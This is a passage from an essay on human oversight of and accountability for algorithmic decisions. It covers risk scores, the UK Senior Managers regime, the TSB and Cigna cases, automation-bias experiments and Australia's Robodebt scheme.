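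American judges disagree with software much more often. *Man and machine* describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment 70 per cent of the time. Compared with judges who didn't have the tool, they showed no statistically significant reduction in mistakes about who would reoffend. The trial compared them with other judges, not with the tool alone, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the tool's recommendations.

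A few reviewers can also be good even when the average is poor. The same review reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked, while the others did worse. A law that gives every judge the same authority to override the algorithm will therefore produce both results. The same is true of an employer that lets managers overrule hiring tests, since those who do so often may have good or bad hunches.

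Reviewers may also correct mistakes mainly in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but more often followed ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them before trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These overrides increased racial disparities, and a rule requiring more overrides would probably have increased them further.

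### When the score leaves out a protected trait

In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess showed that banning a protected trait, such as gender, as an input to a prediction can widen the gap between groups when a person makes the final decision. This happens if the decision-maker has exaggerated beliefs about the groups and uses them to fill in what the software left out.

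For example, the employer's formula from the discussion of credit checks estimates an applicant's quality as 0.64 times her test result plus 0.36 times her group's average. Suppose men average 60 and women 56, but the manager believes women average only 48. A man and a woman, each typical of their group, apply.

If the software uses the applicants' gender and the true averages, it estimates 60 for the man and 0.64 × 56 + 0.36 × 56 = 56 for the woman. A manager who accepts these estimates sees a gap of 4 points. If the law bars the software from using gender, it reports only the test results, and the manager combines them with her own beliefs. She still estimates 60 for the man, but 0.64 × 56 + 0.36 × 48 = 53.1 for the woman, so the gap grows to almost 7 points. If the job requires 55, the woman loses it because of the ban.

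The example depends on the manager trusting the complete estimate. If she still deducts points from women's estimates, including gender offers no protection. And if her beliefs about the averages are correct, removing gender makes no difference, because she fills in the same numbers the software would have used. In a laboratory experiment by Gillis and colleagues, predictions that took account of gender reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions.

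Evidence on the other side comes from the professionals in Germany and Italy, who could still see each applicant's gender. The model without gender led to less gender bias than the model with it. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that the fair model did not let people discriminate more precisely according to their own preferences. Their generic model strongly favoured men, whereas the software in the example corrects a mistaken belief about women. Whether removing a trait helps depends on whether the software or the person is more biased, and legislators who ban the input usually don't know how biased either is.

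### Approval before use

Green argues more broadly, based on the 41 policies he collected, that human oversight fails to provide the promised protection and helps agencies justify using flawed tools by making them look safe. He also argues that it shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

His clearest example is the Detroit police, who arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Suppose the software produces 1,000 matches, of which 960 are false, and an excellent reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and accepts all 40 true ones. She removes 864 mistakes, but 96 of the 136 people she passes on to detectives (about 71 per cent) are innocent, so a tool can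 be unfit for its purpose even when review works very well.

Courts can make the same mistake as agencies. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change a sentence, and should have to meet a higher standard of quality if it can.

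Green proposes that agencies get approval before they use an algorithm for important decisions. An agency would first explain in writing why the tool is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden outright, which is a technique ban, and he mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency would show that the software is accurate and fair, and that the decision doesn't require too much individual judgement. If the agency relied on human oversight, it would have to test whether people can provide that oversight, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's permission for surveillance technology.

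This keeps the human duty but makes the agency prove that it works. It also places responsibility on the people who can still choose not to buy the system. Green found no policy that required testing people and software together before use.

The proposal itself has little evidence behind it. Elected councils can approve bad tools, especially if the mistakes hurt unpopular people, and a private lender has no council to ask. The tests would also need to be large. The careful reviewer from the start of this section reduces errors from 500 to 445 in 10,000 cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, an agency would need her to review more than 6,000 cases whose right answers it already knew.

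## How do rules that name an accountable manager work, and what is their record?

Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose a system. British financial law already does something similar through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The PRA checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the FCA polices how firms treat customers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the idea to a 2013 parliamentary commission, which found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial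 firms, including credit agencies, since December 2019.

The regime does not ban any techniques. *Governing AI across the financial services sector*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that the Bank and the PRA do not usually require or prohibit particular technologies. The regime also doesn't stop lenders from letting software refuse applicants without human involvement, though other laws may. Its human duty falls mainly on accountable managers, and it can affect applicants only through what those managers do.

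### From approval to punishment

A firm can't appoint a senior manager, such as a chief executive or head of risk, until a regulator has approved the candidate as honest, competent and financially sound. Regulators rarely refuse. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications to the PRA and withdrew 98. The PRA interviewed about 5 per cent of candidates, and by then it had never formally rejected one. Some firms probably withdrew because the questions went badly and they expected a rejection.

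Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map that shows how those responsibilities fit together. In a large bank, the head of operations answers for technology, the chief risk officer for risk controls and another manager for consumer lending. A faulty rule for matching debts to people could concern all three, and the map is supposed to show in advance which of them has to deal with it.

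Below this level, the firm itself must certify each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Almost everyone else must follow basic conduct rules. Senior managers have extra rules, including a duty to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, and they remain responsible for how they delegate.

A regulator can publicly censure a manager who breaks these rules, fine her, restrict her role or ban her from the industry. Banks can also withhold bonuses they have promised but not yet paid. A reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

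### Who must prove what

To punish a manager for her firm's failure, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that she was responsible for the activity concerned at the time, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make the manager prove that she had taken reasonable steps. Supporters argued that she knows best what she did and holds the records. Bankers replied that the plan presumed them guilty, and Parliament dropped it in 2016.

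Suppose the manager responsible for data at a British credit agency approves a rule that matches debts to people by surname and first initial. If she launched it after a trial showed her that one in fifty matched debts belonged to a stranger, the regulator should find the third point easy to prove. If nobody ran a trial, the regulator has to argue that she should have asked for one. If she asked for one and her staff gave her a reassuring but wrong result, she is probably safe.

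The named manager is also safe if the agency broke no requirement. A crude score can be lawful, and then no manager answers to the regulator for its mistakes. A rule that names an accountable manager depends on other rules to define what she is accountable for, so it has little effect if those rules require little of a scoring system.

The woman with the stranger's phone bill takes no part in this. A fine on the manager goes to the state and doesn't reopen her application. She can complain separately to the companies and then to the Financial Ombudsman, whose decisions bind them.

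### What firms told their regulator

The PRA's evaluation is the most thorough official study of whether the regime works. In early 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to answer a voluntary survey, and 120 replied. In each firm it questioned the senior manager who oversaw the regime's introduction and the department that administered it. Among the senior managers, 94 per cent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96 per cent of the departments.

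Non-response can't explain this result, because more than 80 per cent of the departments would still have been positive if every firm that stayed silent had disagreed. But the respondents had reasons to answer positively. The managers needed the PRA's approval to hold their jobs, and departments that answered negatively would have been saying that their own work was pointless. PRA officials acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates should be read with caution.

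The question was also vague because it covered behaviour across the industry. When senior managers were asked about their own working practices and those of close colleagues, the share reporting an improvement fell to 83 per cent. Respondents may have been more willing to say that the regime had improved other people's behaviour than their own.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, separately surveyed employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is better evidence, but the mix of firms in the survey changed over those years. Banks had also introduced tougher rules on bonuses, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

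Half the firms in the PRA's survey reported that the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. Lenders could respond by testing credit scores more carefully or by refusing more people whose cases look unusual. The evaluation did not measure either effect, nor did it measure wrong refusals, disparate impact or how quickly customers get mistakes corrected.

### Few cases

In the regime's first four and a half years, firms reported 16 cases of disciplining senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, and 104 of disciplining certified staff. The PRA oversaw about 7,850 senior posts, so firms reported roughly one senior manager case a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the total modest. Firms separately reported nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's bonus. Not every such event breaks a conduct rule, and the periods differ, but the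 gap suggests that some firms punished people without telling the regulator why.

Investigations were also rare. The PRA had opened 26 into individuals since January 2016. Because cases take years, most of the ones it had finished concerned older rules.

In 2018 the two regulators imposed the first fine under the new rules, £642,430 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld an FCA ban on him and a further fine of about £1.1 million over misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so they don't show whether regulators will penalise a manager when a system he oversees fails.

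Regulators appear to have imposed a handful of public penalties on senior managers in a decade. The small number could mean either that managers behave because they fear a fine or that they have no reason to fear one. PRA officials regard the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors, who can ask a firm which named person will fix a problem and by when. About 70 per cent of the supervisors the PRA questioned in 2019 said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. These are again the views of people who work with the regime.

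### The man who answered for a computer system

The closest test of personal liability for a technical system is the case of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 it moved their accounts from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Customers lost access to online banking, payments failed, and service did not return to normal until December.

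SABIS, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and was running it. SABIS relied on dozens of other suppliers. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was the senior manager responsible for this outsourcing.

In December 2022 the regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA said he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, but did not accuse him of causing the faults. According to the PRA, he had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job as the project went on. He had also accepted SABIS's written assurance of readiness without enough challenge, even though parts of it described what suppliers intended to do rather than what they had shown they could do.

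The case establishes that a senior manager can be personally liable for a system that another company built. This matters for scoring because many lenders buy their scores from vendors. A manager who accepts a vendor's letter saying its model is accurate and fair, without asking for test results, is in much the same position as Abarca.

But TSB's failure was unusually easy to notice. Millions of people couldn't reach their money on the same weekend, and Parliament held hearings within weeks. A matching rule that puts debts into the wrong people's credit files harms a few people at a time. Most of them never learn why a lender refused them, so a regulator might not open a case.

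Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2 per cent of the bank's fine. Because he settled, no tribunal decided what steps would have been enough. The decision may have led managers elsewhere to demand better evidence from their suppliers, but nobody has measured whether it did.

### How the regime reaches algorithms

No senior manager's official title mentions algorithms. The PRA covered algorithms in 2023 through SS1/23, which sets out principles for managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong or misused. The principles took effect in May 2024 and resemble older American guidance on model risk. A bank must list its models, rank them by importance, have people independent of the developers check them, and monitor them in use. It must also name at least one approved senior manager with overall responsibility for this framework.

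That manager answers for whether the bank checks its models, and other managers still answer for how their departments use them. If the bank's list omits the score used to refuse the woman, or nobody independent has tested it, the PRA knows whom to ask. But the principles apply only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They don't cover credit agencies or many smaller lenders.

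The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several bankers called the principles pragmatic in discussions with the Bank in late 2025. Several also warned that checking a model by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs no longer works for the most complex systems, and wanted more emphasis on testing the outputs. This changes what counts as a reasonable step. A manager who can't get an explanation of the model can still ask how often it is wrong and for whom.

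In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the regulators and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on an AI system that could harm customers. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and said the Bank was acting. The Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption offers large benefits (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

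An FCA review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, followed in July. The review left the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), but the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

The FCA then published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that senior managers at good firms take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their own areas and bring in expertise where they lack it. Some other firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and controls added later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm that had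 an independent ethics panel review each proposed use before launch.

The examples also confirm the lesson of TSB. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors.

As Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, however, the document creates no new expectations. A firm should be able to say who oversees a system from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. The manager at the credit agency learns that she must know about the matching rule, but not whether checking 500 files would be enough. The FCA can reasonably reply that the right number depends on the system and that firms would check a fixed number just to comply. Most of the bankers at the Bank's discussions didn't want detailed rules for AI yet either, but a manager who has to guess what a tribunal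 would consider reasonable may want them.

### One name or several

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the FCA, received 118 responses. Of the firms already using AI, 84 per cent said they had one or more people accountable for their overall approach to it.

Accountability for particular uses was spread more widely. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 72 per cent assigned it to executive leadership, 64 per cent to developers and data scientists, and 57 per cent to the business departments using the system. Most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

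Sharing accountability can be sensible if each person answers for something different. The developer can answer for whether the matching rule works as designed, the lending department for when it uses the score, and the executive for allowing both. Sharing fails when all three answer for "the AI system" and each assumes another has tested it. The commission that inspired the regime warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The survey didn't show which kind of sharing was more common.

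A manager can also be accountable for a system without understanding it. In the same Bank of England survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The main reason for partial understanding was the use of systems bought from other companies.

The next survey, published on 26 October 2026, drew 196 responses, 105 of which covered the full set of questions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions had changed since 2024, so small differences between the surveys mean little. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) says that most firms report formal accountability structures, typically with business leaders and executive management responsible, so accountability still tends to involve more than one group.

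More worryingly, Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did for systems they had bought. Bought systems made up 53 per cent of those that firms considered highly important. For these, according to Legal 500, 81 per cent of firms relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Abarca had also relied on a supplier's assurance. Relying on an assurance isn't automatically a breach, since a good one can include test results that the firm checks. But many senior managers are evidently answering for systems that their own staff couldn't explain to them.

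Firms were also more likely to have controls before launch than after it. If nobody counts the complaints, the accountable manager may never hear about a bad matching rule.

### Lightening the regime

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out how the government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden, after a consultation that drew 58 responses. Parliament would remove from statute the yearly certification of staff, the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities, and the duty to report breaches of the conduct rules. The regulators could put their own versions of these requirements into their rulebooks. They could also let firms fill some senior posts by giving notice instead of waiting for approval. The regulators changed some rules in April 2026, but the larger changes need an Act of Parliament.

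Firms in favour argued that certification forces large employers to carry out thousands of assessments a year for no clear gain. Several said the certificate had become a formality. A few respondents countered that certification keeps people below the top level accountable, and that without it standards would diverge between firms, especially small ones. Some also feared that firms would appoint unsuitable managers under pressure from a parent company if no regulator reviewed the candidate first.

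In the PRA's survey five years earlier, 86 per cent of firms had said that certification always or mostly promoted better behaviour. The two groups of respondents differ, and a rule can improve conduct and still be too burdensome. But firms praised certification when their regulator asked whether it worked and called it a burden when the government offered to remove it, so neither answer is good evidence of its effect on behaviour. The UK government also cites no measured outcomes for its claim that several of the requirements bring no further improvement.

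The reform leaves the duty to take reasonable steps in place, which is the strongest argument that it will do little harm. But to enforce that duty, the regulator has to prove that a particular manager was responsible for the activity that went wrong, and her statement of responsibilities is the obvious evidence. Losing the statutory version will hardly matter if the regulators keep good statements in their rulebooks, but if they shorten them too much, three managers can each say that somebody else was responsible for the matching rule.

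### Canada's version for government decisions

Canada applies a similar idea to its own civil servants. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government is run. The directive assigns duties to the assistant deputy minister whose programme uses an automated system, or to another official named by the department head. That official must assess the system before launch and publish the result, test the data for bias, tell people about the automation, explain decisions to them and give them a way to challenge the outcome.

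The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines how much human involvement the system requires.

| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
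| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The directive combines two of the approaches. It makes a manager accountable at every level, and at levels III and IV it also bans solely automated decisions by requiring a person to make the final decision. The British regime requires only an accountable manager, who can decide whether anyone reviews individual cases.

The level depends on a score. Levels I to IV each cover a quarter of the scale, and a system with at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards has its score reduced by 15 per cent. A system that scores 56 per cent before the reduction is at level III, where a person must decide. With enough safeguards, its score drops below 50 per cent, to level II, where the department may let software decide alone. This makes sense if the safeguards work, but a department earns the points for having procedures, such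 as consulting experts and keeping records, and it fills in the questionnaire itself.

One example of a level II system is the immigration department's software, which sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility of straightforward ones. Officers decide the rest, and only an officer can refuse an application. This means an application can be mistakenly approved, but not mistakenly refused, without human involvement. The lender in the refused loan could do the same, but its reviewers would then see only the people the score had failed and might come to expect every file to be bad.

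No outside regulator can fine a Canadian official who neglects these duties. The Treasury Board can demand corrections, and the department can discipline her as it would for breaking any other internal policy. Departments seem to have published only a few dozen assessments, which cover a system's purpose and safeguards in detail but rarely include its error rate.

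## Does being answerable improve decisions, or does the name become a formality?

Rules that make a named person answer for a decision are based on the assumption that people judge better when they expect to have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly on students, and found it true only under fairly narrow conditions.

### An audience with unknown views

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in 1999. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming a judgement, that they will have to answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached their judgement than in what they decided.

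Someone who knows her audience's opinion can save effort by adopting it. If she doesn't know it, she has to imagine objections from several sides and may notice flaws in her own reasoning. If she has already committed herself, she mostly looks for arguments that she was right.

The employee who checks the refused loan could be in any of these positions. If her manager has been complaining about bad loans, confirming the score of 54 is the easiest decision to defend. If she knows before opening the file that an outside examiner may ask how she decided, she has a reason to compare the date of birth on the phone bill with the applicant's. If she learns about the examiner only after the refusal has gone out, she has a reason to defend the refusal.

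In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". Some forms make them worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which people held accountable kept putting money into losing investments, gave weight to irrelevant details and avoided risk indiscriminately.

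The condition about unknown views is hard to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know who will judge them, such as a manager or the voters. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate.

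### Answering for the method or the result

An employer can hold a reviewer to account for how she decides or for how her decisions turn out. Most experiments favour the first. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who answered for their method searched for information more thoroughly and judged probabilities better. One proposed explanation is that they felt safe as long as they could defend their procedure, while people who answered for results were too stressed to think flexibly.

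But Patil and colleagues doubt that this carries over to offices. In most of the experiments, nobody told the participants which methods the evaluator considered good, so they had to work out a defensible one for themselves. A bank has a manual, and an employee who answers for following it can complete every step without considering whether the steps make sense. The experiments also tended to treat the two groups differently, with a respectful interview for people who answered for their method and often just a cash bonus for people who answered for results.

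A longer experiment had a different result. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for method, and the gap grew over time. Answering for method made people better at sharing what they knew, which helped others forecast accurately.

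The forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they eventually found out what happened. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a reviewer who answers for results can achieve a perfect record by refusing everyone. People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose every year and shifted the timing of shipments to make sure they did.

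### Answering for automation errors

These experiments mostly concern human judgement without a machine. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives some idea of how people handle a fallible machine. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

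The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability on a similar task in an experiment published in 2000. One group of students did not have to answer for its performance. The other groups expected to have to justify afterwards either their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed or how well they stayed on target. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who answered for speed or staying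 on target did not show the same improvement.

An employer who holds named reviewers to account for how many files they finish may make them feel very answerable, but shouldn't expect them to catch more of the machine's mistakes.

Professionals may also respond less than students do. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. If the feeling does matter, an employer can't create it just by announcing an interview.

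Two later experiments had more encouraging results, but they were small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified combat targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless they had to answer for their mistakes. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner, and told half of them that an interview would follow. This changed how they shared resources with the partner, even with no experimenter in the room. But he told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which might have made them careless.

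Wilkins found only two earlier published experiments on accountability and automation. He also notes that nobody knows how long the effects last. A student who expects an interview in an hour is in a different position from a reviewer in her third year of signing refusals. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that deadlines and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

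### A minute for each oath

The American foreclosure scandal of 2010 is an extreme example of that routine. In about half the states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It can often win without a trial by filing a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the loan records. The rule relies entirely on the employee's duty, backed by the threat of prosecution for lying under oath, and doesn't ban any technique.

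Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month. At 10,000, he had about one minute for each if he worked 21 eight-hour days and did nothing else. He said he compared a few figures with a computer screen and did not read the rest. At ten minutes a document, GMAC would have needed ten people to do his job.

Stephan's name was on every page, and for years this made no difference. Judges trusted the statements because they were sworn, and few borrowers had a lawyer who could question him. The practice became known when a lawyer defending a Maine woman's home from foreclosure questioned Stephan under oath about how he worked. The judge withdrew a ruling that had favoured the lender. Several large banks suspended foreclosures that autumn, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal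 government and 49 states.

Federal regulators checked 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 companies and found that nearly all the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. In a few cases the foreclosure should have stopped anyway, for example because the borrower was bankrupt or protected by military service. The false oaths may therefore have concealed fewer wrongful foreclosures than people feared at the time, although the regulators did not fully analyse each borrower's payment history and could have missed mistakes in the amounts owed. But the signatures don't explain this, because signers who looked at a file for only a minute would have missed most errors.

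To make the oath meaningful, the settlement required signers to review the records themselves and barred companies from paying them by volume in ways that encouraged haste. Prosecutors also charged one person who had organised a signing operation, Lorraine Brown. She had run DocX, a document company whose employees signed other people's names, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

### Denials in batches

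Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors did these reviews in bulk. The company had a list, called PXDX, of which tests it would cover for which illnesses. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials without opening the patients' files, according to internal documents and former employees.

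Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else during working hours, she would have had only about ten seconds for each.

Cigna's doctors formally made the final decisions, and their names appeared on the denial letters. But the company sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. This made them accountable for speed, like the students in the flight simulator whose accountability did not reduce their mistakes.

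The duty to have a person review claims had protected patients in a way legislators may not have intended. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. Once a denial cost almost nothing, refusing small claims became worthwhile. When Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. It also estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

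Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe it as a way to reject claims unexamined. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

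Muney may be right about many of the denials, since a careful doctor applying the same policy would often have reached the same answer. ProPublica's figures show how little time the doctors spent but not how many denials were wrong. In one case, Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid the $350.

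Several states then passed laws, although by then legislators were worried about AI in health insurance generally. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred insurers from letting software alone deny it. This combines a ban on fully automated denials with a duty on a human to decide, but Cigna's doctors were licensed too. Arizona's 2025 law targets batch signing more directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

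In March 2025, North Dakota's legislature also received Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* as testimony. Nobody has yet measured whether the new laws changed how many claims insurers wrongly deny.

### Robodebt

In Australia the mistake was in the method. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the government tested and then rolled out a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If a recipient couldn't explain a difference, the software could divide the annual income evenly over the employment period in the tax records, often the whole year, and calculate a debt from the averages.

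Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her $26,000 in earnings averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that she received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $5,850, although she had no income while she was claiming and owes nothing.

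The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. In November 2019, it stopped calculating debts by averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It later agreed to repay the money.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission (an independent public inquiry) found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law. According to early papers, the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 stated that no legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented the proposal, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

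Social Services was responsible for the law and Human Services ran the scheme, so each could treat the question of legality as partly the other's job. Several tribunal decisions in 2017 held that averaging was unlawful in these cases. The government did not appeal, so no court ruled on the point, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that reached the same conclusion, but the department never had it finalised. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, for an opinion until 2019.

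An explicit technique ban would probably have helped. Existing law already meant that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt, but establishing this took legal argument. If one sentence in the statute had banned calculating debts from averaged income, the proposal to the cabinet could hardly have stated that the law didn't need changing, and each recipient could have quoted the sentence in an appeal. But officials who ignored legal advice and tribunals might have ignored a clearer rule for a while too, and somebody would still have had to take the government to court.

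A ban on solely automated decisions would have done less. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, sometimes after investigating a case by hand, and the $5,850 would still have been wrong if an employee had approved it. The employee would have had to obtain payslips for each fortnight to find the mistake, and the scheme saved money by avoiding that work.

Australia already had something like a named owner. Under its social security law, a decision made by a computer counts as a decision of the department's secretary, its most senior official. The secretary was therefore legally responsible for every debt without having to look at any. Naming her more prominently would have changed little unless she also had to certify personally that the method was lawful and attach the legal advice. A false certificate would have been easier to punish than a failure to speak up. In 2024 the public service's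 own inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached its code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had left.

Some staff saw the problem early. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance cases, wrote to senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. She understood the fault better than her superiors seemed to, but she had no power to stop the letters.

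### Blame without control

If the public had blamed employees like Taylor for Robodebt, those employees would have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator who had little control over an accident can take the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

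One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the panel was easy to misread.

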